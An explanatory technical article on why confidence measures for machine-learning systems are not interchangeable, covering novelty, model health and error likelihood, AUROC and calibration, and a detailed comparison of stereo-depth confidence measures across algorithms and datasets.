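# Why confidence measures for machine-learning systems are not interchangeable

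## What a confidence measure is and what it can track

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the known answers for a set of examples called the training data. The trained model then takes new inputs and returns a prediction for each, such as a label for a photograph, a distance for every pixel of a camera image, or the next word of a sentence. It returns a prediction for any input in the right format. A network trained only to label pictures "cat" or "dog" will give one of those labels to a picture of an airplane.

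A confidence measure assigns each prediction a number meant to show how far a user can rely on it. Many models already compute a number that can serve this purpose. A typical image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the largest of these numbers, and that number, the maximum softmax probability, is the simplest confidence measure in common use. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that it tends to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones or for inputs from a different source than the training data. Other measures need a separate calculation, such as comparing the input with the training data or repeating the prediction on altered copies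 of the input.

The number has no effect until engineers add a threshold, a value below which the system rejects the prediction or takes a safe action. A car might slow down, or a diagnostic program might pass the scan to a doctor. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong predictions and also more right ones. (Some published measures, distances for instance, grow as matters get worse. Reversing the sign brings them into line.)

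Confidence measures are not interchangeable, even though many of them run from 0 to 1. By 2021, researchers had compared more than fifty measures for a single stereo-vision task. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) is a report the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). It outlines assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It includes confidence measures as possible guards, components that watch a model in operation and trigger a recovery action. The report warns that the outputs of different measures may not be directly comparable, and that a measure based on similarity to the training data may be unsuitable for monitoring the system's health, or vice versa.

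That caution applies to both a measure's scale and its target, and the two call for different remedies. YOLO, a widely used object detector, illustrates the problem with scale. It gives each box it draws a score representing the probability that the box holds an object multiplied by the overlap between the drawn box and the true one. As Bloomfield and colleagues point out, a score of 50% could mean an even chance of an object in a perfectly placed box, or certainty of an object in a badly placed one. Engineers can often work around an odd scale by testing the measure and choosing a suitable threshold, but no threshold will make a measure respond to something it does not track.

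### Novelty, health and error

An input-similarity measure falls as the input becomes less like the training data. It is meant to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source or distribution than the training data. Some of these inputs belong to a class absent from the training data, like the airplane above, so the model cannot be right about them. The model is often right, however, when the content is familiar and the conditions are new, such as fog or a different camera.

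The point at which an input counts as novel is partly a matter of choice. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of test photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. They found no principled point in the series at which to start calling the photographs novel.

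A model-health measure falls when the model is unstable, in an unusual internal state or faulty. The Adelard report uses "health" in two senses. The narrow sense is stability. If small changes to the input flip the prediction, the model's answer at that point deserves less trust. The wider sense covers the overall condition of the running system, including unusual patterns of activity inside the network, abnormal use of computing resources and faulty hardware. A measure of stability may miss a damaged memory chip that makes the model give the same wrong answer every time.

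Error likelihood is the probability that a particular prediction is wrong, whatever the cause. It is specific to one model. If engineers replace the network with another trained on the same data, the same inputs remain novel, but the new network makes errors on different inputs.

These targets overlap in practice, which is why people confuse them, but a prediction can be wrong even when the input is familiar. For example, one of the classifiers that Guérin and colleagues used mislabels 127 of the 50,000 images in its training set, and no input could be more familiar than a training image.

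### Where a measure is computed

A confidence measure's position in a system is not enough to establish what it tracks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts external monitors by whether they analyse the model's input, its internal representation or its output. This classification identifies where a monitor gets its data, but not what makes its score fall.

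*Prediction Confidence from Neighbors* (Philipsen and Moeslund, 2020) uses the distance between a new sample's features and those of nearby training samples. Features are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes from an input before it reaches an answer. The distance measures the sample's novelty, even though the calculation uses the model's internals. The paper also reports that the distance correlates with prediction error, and proposes using it to accept or reject predictions.

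A feature distance measures how novel an input is as the network represents it, and the network may not represent differences that its task never required. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not rewarded the network for telling dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily, and a feature distance could hardly separate the dogs from the familiar classes. While a feature distance uses the network's internals to assess an input, a stability test assesses the model and can do so from outside, by altering inputs and comparing outputs.

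Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, classify monitors by where their signal is computed. They argue that an anomaly in a signal from inside the model may come from unfamiliar data or from the model's mishandling of familiar data. They therefore reserve the name "out-of-distribution monitor" for calculations on the input and accompanying data, and class everything computed from the model's internals or outputs as a monitor of model error. They are right that the internal signal mixes two causes, but the new label does not separate them, so a feature distance classed as a monitor of model error still responds to both.

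### How to score a measure

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from. A miss is then a wrong prediction that the monitor accepts, and a false alarm is a correct prediction that it rejects. Both terms depend on what the monitor is meant to detect. If it is meant to detect novelty, an alarm on an unfamiliar input is correct even when the model's prediction is right.

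Ranking quality is how well a measure places correct predictions above wrong ones, regardless of its scale. The usual metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct predictions rejected at every confidence threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

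Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a score separates familiar inputs from novel ones, rather than right predictions from wrong ones, so an AUROC means little unless the reader knows which two groups are being compared. In the experiment with the dogs, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.537 for using the feature distance to detect novel inputs.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, and *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) treats it as a separate task from detecting individual failures. A model that is right on 91.5% of a dataset and assigns confidence 0.915 to every prediction is perfectly calibrated on that dataset but has an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every confidence value in a perfect ranking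 ruins its calibration but leaves its AUROC at 1.

Rescaling a model's outputs can correct its calibration, but whether it preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence depends on what is rescaled. Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière et al., 2020) states that this does not affect the ranking. That is guaranteed only if the confidence value itself passes through a strictly increasing function. Temperature scaling does not meet this condition when there are three or more classes, so it can change the ranking. Suppose one input's top logit leads its two rivals by 1 and 10, and another's leads both rivals by 1.8. Their maximum softmax probabilities are 0.73 and 0.75. Dividing the logits by two changes these probabilities to 0.62 and 0.55, which reverses their order.

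A threshold likewise has meaning only for a particular measure. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss an experiment on traffic signs and small photographs in which two measures separated right from wrong predictions about equally well, one with a threshold of 0.7 and the other with 0.9. They conclude that a safety requirement has to specify how many wrong predictions the system may accept and how many right ones it must accept, not just a confidence value. Engineers then have to find the matching threshold each time they train or retrain the model.

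### A thousand inputs

Two confidence measures can disagree widely when they measure different things, even if each is perfect. In an invented example, a model processes 1,000 inputs, of which 900 are familiar and 100 are novel.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Novel | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

A perfect novelty detector rejects only the 100 novel inputs. It catches 40 of the 85 errors and also rejects 60 correct predictions. Its AUROC is 1 for detecting novelty and 0.70 for detecting errors. A perfect error detector rejects only the 85 wrong predictions. It does not flag the 60 novel inputs that the model predicted correctly, and its AUROC for detecting novelty is 0.68.

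Those 60 silent cases matter to a safety argument. The model errs on 5% of familiar inputs and 40% of novel ones, so an operator would want to know that the system had left the conditions its engineers tested, even when its answers happened to be right.

DeVries and Taylor (2018) reason in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* that people are less confident in foreign situations, so a model with well-calibrated confidence should also be able to identify out-of-distribution inputs. This can hold in the example. If only novelty distinguishes the risky inputs from the safe ones, the best available estimate is 0.95 for every familiar input and 0.60 for every novel one. That measure is perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 inputs and also detects novelty perfectly. But if the measure can also pick out the novel inputs that the model handles well and the familiar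 ones that it handles badly, it can become worse at detecting novelty as it gets better at estimating the likelihood of error.

Tests on real data support the example. Guérin and colleagues used the known labels of their test sets to simulate a perfect novelty detector, and measured the share of the model's errors it caught. In the 18 tests where the novel images belonged to unknown classes, the median share was below 93%. Those tests overstate how well the detector would do where novel inputs are rarer, because each adds a whole second dataset on which every prediction is wrong by construction. With fewer novel inputs, errors on familiar ones would make up more of the total. On altered images (changed brightness, blur, coarse pixels) and images manipulated to fool the model, the perfect novelty detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

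Two imperfect monitors can also catch mostly different errors, even when they catch about the same number. Dario and colleagues tested a network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. One monitor checked four properties of the image itself, such as brightness and saturation, against their usual range in the training data. Another checked whether values from the network's last layer before the output stayed within the ranges recorded for correct detections. The image monitor caught errors amounting to 4.1% of all images and the network monitor 4.0%, but their false alarms came to 15.0% and 6.6%. Together they caught 7.1%, so only about 1% of the images were errors that both had caught.

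The gap widened when Dario and colleagues added random noise to the images. At the middle of three noise levels, the network made errors on 60% of the images. The image monitor rejected every image, so it caught all of those errors but also rejected the 40% that the network had handled correctly. The network monitor caught errors on 3.7% of the images and raised false alarms on 14.6%. This may be partly because it checks only the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to check when the network misses a runway.

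## Stereo depth: what the published measures compute

Stereo matching estimates distance from two photographs taken side by side at the same moment. An object's horizontal position differs between the two pictures, and this difference, called the disparity and measured in pixels, is larger for nearer objects. Distance equals the cameras' focal length in pixels times the gap between them, divided by the disparity. For cameras half a metre apart with a focal length of 700 pixels, a disparity of 35 puts an object 10 metres away, and a disparity of 7 puts it at 50 metres. Overestimating each disparity by one pixel shortens the first distance by about 0.3 metres and the second by more than 6 metres, so confidence in a disparity is not the same as confidence in a distance.

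The hard part is matching each point in one picture to its counterpart in the other. Software first aligns the pictures so that matching points lie on the same row. For each pixel in the left picture, the algorithm compares a small patch around it with the patch at each candidate disparity in the right picture. It gives each comparison a matching cost, which is low when the patches look alike. The costs for one pixel, plotted against disparity, form its cost curve, and the curves for all the pixels form the cost volume. The simplest algorithms pick the disparity with the lowest cost, a rule called winner-take-all.

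An ideal cost curve has one sharp dip. A blank wall produces a flat valley, because every patch along it looks the same, and a picket fence produces several dips of similar depth. A point that only one camera can see has no match, but the algorithm still assigns it a disparity. A stereo confidence measure gives each pixel a number meant to expose such failures.

Traditional stereo algorithms follow hand-written rules and do not learn from data. Most newer algorithms are neural networks, and researchers have tried many of the same confidence measures on both kinds.

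### How many measures there are

Hu and Mordohai (2012), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Confidence Measures for Stereo Vision*, compared 17 measures. Poggi, Tosi and Mattoccia (2017), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Confidence Measures in a Machine Learning World*, counted 52, or 76 with variants. The 24 extra entries come from varying the window size, which is how large a neighbourhood a measure examines around each pixel. In the run-time table of the 2017 supplement, eight of the measures have four rows each, one for every window size, which brings the total to 76 rows.

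*On the confidence of stereo matching in a deep-learning era* (Poggi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) was the next survey. Counting each measure once regardless of window size, it lists 73, up from 52 in the previous survey. Most of the growth was in learned measures, which rose from 7 to 24. Hand-crafted measures, whose formulas were written by people, rose from 45 to 49.

The "over 50" measures that Bloomfield and colleagues mention in the Adelard report are the 52 from 2017. Their bibliography scrambles the authors' names, but the title and year match. More measures have been published since. For example, *Integrating Disparity Confidence Estimation into Relative Depth Prior-Guided Unsupervised Stereo Matching* (2025) adds one that is guided by an estimate of relative depth and has no learned parameters of its own.

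### Reading a single cost curve

About half of the hand-crafted measures use the cost curve. Some use only its lowest cost and a few other points, and others use the whole curve. Two invented curves show how far such measures can disagree.

| Disparity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, curve A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Cost, curve B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

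Both curves are lowest at disparity 2, so winner-take-all picks 2 for both pixels. Both have a second dip at disparity 4. In the formulas below, c₁ is the lowest cost and c₂ is the cost at the bottom of the second-lowest dip.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching score | −c₁ | −0.20 | −0.60 | A |
| Maximum margin | c₂ − c₁ | 0.05 | 0.15 | B |
| Peak ratio | c₂ / c₁ | 1.25 | 1.25 | tie |
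| Curvature | sum of the costs on either side of the minimum, − 2c₁ | 0.70 | 0.45 | A |
| Winner margin | (c₂ − c₁) / sum of all costs | 0.015 | 0.031 | B |

Curve A could come from a fence, where the best match is excellent and the next picket matches almost as well. Curve B could come from a shiny surface that looks different to each camera, where no match is good but one is somewhat better than the rest. The matching score measures only how good the best match is, and the maximum margin only how much better it is than the next best. Determining which pixel's match is more likely to be correct requires a test on scenes with known distances, because the curves alone don't provide enough information.

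A low matching cost does not reliably indicate a correct match. When Hu and Mordohai kept the 10% of matches with the lowest cost in Teddy, a standard test image, 28.8% of them were wrong. When they chose the same number of matches with a measure that also compares the image with itself, 4.62% were wrong. Pixels in uniform areas have costs close to zero at many disparities, while richly textured pixels can have higher costs even when the match is correct.

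The matching score and the maximum margin are in units of cost, which depend on how the algorithm compares patches. One common method adds up differences in colour. Another, the census transform, turns each patch into a string of bits and counts the bits that differ. Multiplying every cost by 100 would turn curve A's margin of 0.05 into 5 but leave its peak ratio at 1.25.

The peak ratio has no unit. Its minimum is 1, it has no upper limit, and it is undefined when the lowest cost is zero. Adding a constant to every cost changes the peak ratio but not the margin. If every cost in both curves rose by 0.10, the peak ratios would be 1.17 for A and 1.21 for B, so they would no longer be tied. A difference in exposure between the two cameras could have roughly that effect.

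Many of these measures also have a "naive" version, which replaces c₂ with the second-lowest cost anywhere on the curve, even right beside the minimum. Suppose curve A's cost at disparity 1 were 0.22 instead of 0.50. The peak ratio would stay at 1.25, because the second dip is unchanged, but the naive peak ratio would fall to 1.10. The naive version thus also gives a lower score to a flat valley, where the algorithm may be only a pixel out. It also has a practical advantage, because the ordinary peak ratio is undefined for an ideal curve, which has only one dip.

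OpenCV, a popular open-source vision library, applies the same idea with a threshold. In its *StereoSGBM* algorithm, a setting called the uniqueness ratio fixes the percentage by which the best cost must beat the second best. The documentation recommends 5 to 15, and both invented curves would pass at any value in that range.

Among the measures that use the whole curve, the maximum likelihood measure comes closest to looking like a probability. It applies the softmax from image classification to the negative costs, after dividing them by a scale setting s:

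exp(−c₁/s) / sum over all disparities of exp(−c/s)

With s = 1, the measure gives A 0.23 and B 0.20. With s = 0.1, it gives A 0.60 and B 0.66, so the choice of s changes which pixel has the higher confidence. Hu and Mordohai derive the measure by assuming that costs follow a normal distribution and that every disparity is equally likely beforehand. If those assumptions fail, the result is still between 0 and 1, but it need not match how often the algorithm is right.

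### Reading the rest of the scene

The other hand-crafted families use information beyond one pixel's cost curve. For each family, the table gives the number of measures in the 2021 review and an example, with the example's range when costs run from 0 to 1.

| What the family reads | Measures | Example | Unit and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum and nearby values | 15 | Matching score | Cost, −1 to 0 |
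| The whole cost curve | 9 | Maximum likelihood | No unit, 0 to 1 |
| Agreement between left and right | 7 | Left-right consistency | Pixels of disparity, 0 or below |
| The disparity map | 8 | Disparity agreement | Count, 1 to 25 in a 5 × 5 window |
| The left image alone | 5 | Distance from left border | Pixels of position, 0 to the largest disparity |
| The image matched with itself | 3 | Self-aware matching | Correlation, −1 to 1 |
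| Steps inside one algorithm | 2 | Consistent scanlines | Count, 0 to the number of directions |

Left-right consistency runs the matching in both directions and compares the resulting disparities. Suppose the pixel at position 100 in the left image has a disparity of 12, which matches it to position 88 in the right image. If the right image's disparity map also has 12 at position 88, the measure is 0. If it has 15 there, the measure is −3. The values are whole numbers, so many pixels get the same score. OpenCV's *Stereo Correspondence* documentation includes this check with a default tolerance of one pixel. The check can miss wrong matches in a repeated pattern, because the algorithm may make the same wrong match in both directions.

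The uniqueness constraint belongs to the same family. When several left pixels match the same right pixel, the one with the lowest matching cost gets 1 and the others get 0. Pixels without such a conflict also get 1. Because the measure is binary, it has no threshold to tune and cannot rank the pixels that get 1.

Measures in the disparity-map family don't use the costs. They give low confidence to disparities that do not fit their surroundings. Disparity agreement counts the pixels in a window that share the centre pixel's disparity. The median deviation, −|d − median of the window|, measures how far a disparity d is from the window's median, in pixels. Both measures assume that surfaces are smooth. Disparity changes from row to row on a road running away from the camera, so disparity agreement can be low there even if every pixel is correct.

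Measures computed from the left image alone do not use the stereo algorithm's answer, so their values would stay the same if the algorithm were replaced with a better one. One is the distance from the left border, min(x, largest disparity), where x is the pixel's horizontal position. It is low in a strip that the right camera may not see. Another is the horizontal change in brightness, |∇ₓI|, used on the theory that textured areas are easier to match.

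Self-matching compares the left image with shifted copies of itself. Distinctiveness is the lowest matching cost over all nonzero shifts. It is near 0 for a patch of fence, where another picket looks the same, and higher for a patch that occurs only once. The self-aware measure, which did well on Teddy, computes the correlation between the pixel's ordinary cost curve and its self-matching curve. If the match is correct, the two curves should have a similar shape around the chosen disparity, even on a repetitive pattern.

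The last two measures work only with semi-global matching, a widely used algorithm that adds up costs along several directions across the image. One counts how many of those directions would give the final answer on their own.

Even measures in the same unit can be incomparable. A left-right consistency of −3 pixels means that two disparity maps disagree by 3 pixels, while a distance of 3 pixels from the border is a position in the image. The direction of a scale can also change between papers. Hu and Mordohai put a minus sign in front of the number of dips in a cost curve, so that more dips mean less confidence. The 2017 supplement and the 2021 review omit it. The review does put a minus sign in front of the variance of disparities in a window, but the supplement does not.

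The formula for the uniqueness constraint cost seems to be reversed in both documents. It gives 0 to pixels that lose a conflict and −c₁ to all others. Since costs are never negative, the losing pixels get the highest confidence. The experiments may have used a different convention, but an engineer who copied the printed formula into a guard would reject the wrong pixels.

### Learned measures

Nine of the 24 learned measures in the 2021 review use random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. The forests' inputs are mostly the hand-crafted measures above. One forest takes eight of them from five families, including the matching score, left-right consistency and the distance from the image border. Training uses scenes where a laser scanner or a computer-generated model supplies the true distances, and it finds combinations of the inputs that separate correct disparities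 from wrong ones.

The other 15 are neural networks that work from less processed data. CCNN receives only a 9 × 9 patch of the disparity map, so it learns to recognize faulty disparities without using the photographs. LAF, a later network, combines the disparity map, the left image and the cost volume.

Learned measures are meant to estimate the likelihood of error directly, but unlike a fixed formula, they depend on training data. Like a stereo network, they can therefore be applied to conditions that their training data did not cover. Lee, Ka and colleagues (2024) warn in *Modeling Stereo-Confidence Out of the End-to-End Stereo-Matching Network* that such measures may perform poorly on out-of-distribution data.

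Computing time also varies widely. In Poggi and colleagues' test on one pair of driving images with a desktop processor, the matching score took less than a thousandth of a second, the self-aware measure took 4 seconds and the slowest forest took 33 seconds, excluding about 2 seconds of shared preparation. The code was not fully optimised, but delays anywhere near the slower times would be too long for a braking system.

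### When the cost curve is hidden

Many recent networks take in two images and output a disparity map without exposing any cost volume they compute internally. Lee and colleagues add that developers of safety-critical systems may keep the internals confidential. Outsiders then cannot compute the measures that need the cost curve.

Access to the internals solves only part of the problem. Poggi and colleagues tested measures on GANet, a network that assigns a probability to each disparity and returns the weighted average. That average may not fall at a dip in the curve. On curve A, weights from the likelihood formula with s = 0.1 would give an average disparity of 2.7, close to disparity 3, where the match is poor. They therefore made GANet pick the single most probable disparity instead. This raised the share of wrong pixels from 26.89% to 28.61% on indoor scenes from the Middlebury dataset,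 though it lowered the share on driving scenes. The measures were thus tested on slightly different predictions from those the network normally makes.

Newer designs rely even less on a single cost curve. *OmniDS* (2026) describes cost volumes with iterative refinement as the dominant approach in stereo matching. RAFT-Stereo, for example, repeatedly looks up stored comparisons and adjusts its disparity estimate, so the final estimate need not be the lowest point on any stored curve.

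Lee and colleagues do not need the hidden curve because they test how the network's output changes when its input is shifted. If they slide the right image sideways by two pixels, every correct disparity should change by two. They run the network at five shifts from −2 to 2 and compute U, the total departure from the expected disparities divided by four. Confidence is 0.5 raised to the power U. Suppose the network should return 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 across the five shifts, but returns 26 instead of 32 at the last one. The total departure is 6, U is 1.5 and the confidence is 0.35. This is a stability test, which makes it a model-health measure in the narrow sense, although they designed it to detect ambiguous matches. It requires five runs of the network instead of one.

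Other measures use the spread among several predictions. *Confidence-aware Monocular Depth Estimation for Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026) trains copies of a stereo network from different random starting points and converts the variance of their disparities into a confidence value. *Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?* (2026) draws ten predictions from one generative network and takes their standard deviation. The standard deviation averaged 0.161 pixels at object edges and 0.029 pixels inside objects.

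### Stereo measures and unfamiliar scenes

None of the 49 hand-crafted measures compares an input with training data. Fog may well lower the maximum margin, because it washes out texture and flattens the cost curve, but a blank wall does the same on a clear day. Fog would lower the margin just as much if the training set were full of it. An object unlike anything in the training set can still produce a perfect cost curve if it has a crisp pattern.

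This limits what the stereo studies can support in a safety argument. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the 2017 comparison just before warning that a similarity measure may not monitor a system's health. The comparison is good evidence that the measures vary and that their scales don't match. The difference between measuring novelty and measuring health needs other evidence, and the report draws its own examples from two measures for neural networks.

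Some recent stereo work does aim to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Gaussian Mixture based Evidential Learning for Stereo Matching* (2024) lists detecting domain shift among the purposes of an uncertainty estimate. Its network separately estimates data uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the images, and model uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what the network has learned. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Disparity Uncertainty for Robust and Efficient Stereo Matching*, also estimate the two separately, and say that earlier methods struggled to do so. A blank wall should raise data uncertainty and an unfamiliar kind of scene should raise model uncertainty, but a single cost curve cannot separate the two.

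## Stereo depth: how the ranking changes with the algorithm and the data

The best stereo confidence measure depends on the algorithm that produced the disparities. In their 2021 review, Poggi and colleagues tested hand-crafted and learned measures on five stereo algorithms, and a different hand-crafted measure came first with each.

Four of the five algorithms are conventional pipelines that combine one of two matching costs with one of two smoothing methods. The census transform cost compares patches as strings of bits, and the MCCNN cost comes from a neural network trained to score how alike two patches are. For smoothing, cross-based cost aggregation (CBCA) adds up the costs of nearby pixels with similar brightness. Semi-global matching (SGM) also penalises jumps in disparity between neighbouring pixels, which gives a smoother and more accurate map. The fifth algorithm, GANet, is a neural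 network.

The tests used five datasets. Driving has computer-generated street scenes. KITTI 2012 and KITTI 2015 have real street scenes, with distances measured by a laser scanner. Middlebury has 15 indoor scenes, and ETH3D has 27 low-resolution greyscale pairs. A disparity counted as wrong if it was off by more than 3 pixels on the three street datasets, or by more than 1 pixel on the other two.

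### The area under the error curve

For each image, Poggi and colleagues sort the pixels by confidence, keep the most confident 5%, and calculate the share that are wrong. They repeat this for the top 10%, 15% and so on up to the whole image. The measure's score is the area under the curve of error rate against the share of pixels kept. A good measure ranks the wrong pixels last, so a lower score is better. The review calls this area an AUC, but it is not the AUROC described earlier, for which higher is better. Other researchers call the procedure sparsification, because removing pixels leaves a sparser map.

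Random confidence values leave the error rate about the same however many pixels remain, so their expected area equals the algorithm's error rate, e. Even a perfect measure has an area above zero. It keeps all the correct pixels first, so there are no errors until the share kept, x, reaches 1 − e. After that, the errors make up x − (1 − e) of the image, and the error rate among the pixels kept is

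(x − (1 − e)) / x = 1 − (1 − e)/x

The area under this curve from x = 1 − e to x = 1 is

e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

The best possible area is 0.0215 for an error rate of 20% and 0.0013 for an error rate of 5%. Random confidence values for an algorithm that is wrong on 2% of pixels have an expected area of 0.02, which is lower than a perfect measure could achieve at an error rate of 20%. The areas therefore cannot be compared across algorithms with different error rates.

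The formula applies to one image at a time, and the review averages the results over each dataset. Because the formula curves upwards, this average is higher than the value the formula gives for the average error rate. For example, two images with error rates of 10% and 30% have best possible areas of 0.005 and 0.050, which average 0.028, while the formula gives 0.0215 for their average error rate of 20%.

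The review multiplies all areas by 100, which puts them on the same scale as error rates in percent. These are the results on KITTI 2012 for the matching score, the measure that uses only the lowest cost. The gap closed is how far the measure gets from the random result toward the best possible one. The rank is among all hand-crafted measures, averaged over the five datasets.

| Algorithm | Error rate | Best possible area | Matching score's area | Gap closed | Rank |
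|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census-CBCA | 27.19 | 4.72 | 17.12 | 45% | 30 |
| Census-SGM | 10.33 | 0.79 | 3.55 | 71% | 14 |
| MCCNN-SGM | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 89% | 7 |
| GANet | 8.62 | 0.57 | 2.69 | 74% | 1 |

The matching score closes more of the gap with MCCNN-SGM, where it ranks 7th, than with GANet, where it ranks 1st, so a measure can rank high just because the others did badly.

The area also averages over every possible threshold, while a working system uses one. Suppose an image has ten pixels, two of them wrong. Ranked from most to least confident, the wrong pixels come fifth and tenth under measure A, and seventh and eighth under measure B. Averaging the error rate as pixels are added one at a time in that order gives 0.095 for A and 0.082 for B, so B scores better. But a system that needs nine of the ten pixels would keep one wrong pixel with A and two with B.

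### Five algorithms, five winners

The table shows how eight hand-crafted measures rank with each algorithm. The average peak ratio computes the peak ratio for the same two disparities at each pixel in a window and combines the results.

| Measure | Census-CBCA | MCCNN-CBCA | Census-SGM | MCCNN-SGM | GANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity agreement | 1 | 2 | 26 | 17 | 29 |
| Average peak ratio | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
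| Variance of disparity | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| Winner margin | 11 | 15 | 8 | 1 | 39 |
| Matching score | 30 | 25 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Peak ratio | 6 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 47 |
| Left-right consistency | 31 | 32 | 37 | 38 | 32 |
| Intensity variance | 47 | 40 | 45 | 46 | 45 |
| *Measures ranked* | 47 | 47 | 49 | 49 | 47 |

Disparity agreement, which counts the neighbours that share a pixel's disparity, does well with the CBCA pipelines because their errors tend to be scattered. SGM smooths the map, so a wrong disparity is more likely to match its neighbours. GANet's maps are even smoother, and the measure is almost useless with them on KITTI 2012, where its area is 7.85, compared with 8.62 for random values.

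The peak ratio drops from 3rd with MCCNN-SGM to last with GANet, where it does worse than chance on all five datasets. The winner margin ranks 1st with MCCNN-SGM but barely beats chance with GANet. Both measures depend on the second dip in the cost curve. Poggi and colleagues suggest that GANet's training is responsible, because it pushes the network to produce a single peak of probability, which leaves the second dip missing or meaningless. The naive versions, which use the second-lowest cost wherever it is, rank 14th and 13th with GANet.

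That training may also explain why the matching score comes first. Poggi and colleagues turned GANet's probabilities into costs by reversing their sign, so the matching score is the highest probability that GANet assigns to any disparity. This is the same quantity as an image classifier's maximum softmax probability. Three other measures, including the maximum likelihood measure, have the same area to two decimals on every dataset, so the four tie for first place.

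Measures computed from the left image alone do badly with every algorithm. One of them, intensity variance, gives higher confidence to patches with more variation in brightness. With Census-CBCA, it does much worse than random values, with an area of 34.29 against 27.19 on KITTI 2012 and 41.03 against 22.28 on KITTI 2015. It still carries information, because reversing its sign would make it useful with Census-CBCA. But with MCCNN-SGM on KITTI 2012, it beats random values (5.22 against 6.08), so the same reversal would make it worse.

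These reversals matter when engineers update a system. If they replace Census-CBCA with Census-SGM to reduce errors but keep disparity agreement as the confidence measure, the earlier evidence that the measure works no longer applies, even though its formula and the cameras are the same. They would have to test it again on the new algorithm's errors.

### How the datasets change the winner

Each rank in the table comes from an average over five datasets, and the datasets with the most errors have the most influence. With Census-SGM, the error rate is 33.25% on the synthetic Driving images and 10.33% on KITTI 2012. Disparity agreement ranks 26th overall with this algorithm but has the lowest area of all 49 measures on ETH3D. Its average is high mainly because of Driving, where its area is 23.53, compared with 13.75 for the variance of disparity.

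The first-place ranking with GANet also depends on the synthetic images. On all four real datasets, the average peak ratio has the lowest area, but it ranks only 11th overall.

| With GANet | Driving | KITTI 2012 | KITTI 2015 | Middlebury | ETH3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching score | 6.71 | 2.69 | 4.33 | 13.47 | 3.65 |
| Average peak ratio | 11.45 | 2.48 | 3.91 | 12.82 | 3.47 |
| Random values | 16.66 | 8.62 | 10.02 | 28.61 | 10.80 |

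Driving is part of SceneFlow, the synthetic collection on which GANet was trained, so an engineer choosing a measure for real streets would have good reason to ignore that column and pick the average peak ratio. That measure has a small advantage in this comparison, though, because the review reports the best-performing window size for measures that use a window, while the matching score has no such setting to choose.

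Two measures can also differ slightly in rank when they perform equally well. With Census-SGM, the maximum margin ranks 2nd and the non-linear margin 3rd. The non-linear margin is an exponential function of the maximum margin, so both put all pixels in the same order and have identical areas.

### Learned measures under domain shift

The performance of a learned measure also depends on the images used to train it. Poggi and colleagues trained each learned measure twice, once on 22 synthetic image pairs from Driving and once on 20 real pairs from KITTI 2012. Testing the version trained on synthetic images on the real datasets shows the effect of domain shift, a difference between the data a measure is trained on and the data it is later used on.

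With Census-CBCA, the neural network LAF ranked 1st of 23 learned measures on synthetic images but 8th on real ones. MPN, a network that uses two of LAF's three inputs (the cost volume and the disparity map), ranked 17th on the synthetic images and 1st on the real ones. On the synthetic images, LAF's area was 13.76 and MPN's was 16.22, where smaller is better. Averaged over the four real datasets, LAF's area was 8.35 and MPN's was 7.51.

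The effect of domain shift on the ranking also depended on the stereo algorithm. Between synthetic and real images, LAF stayed in 1st place with Census-SGM but fell from 1st to 10th with MCCNN-SGM. The top-ranked measure for MCCNN-SGM on real images was a network that examines patches from both the left and the right disparity map. It had ranked 23rd of 24 on the synthetic images, so a developer who selected a measure by its synthetic results would have dismissed it.

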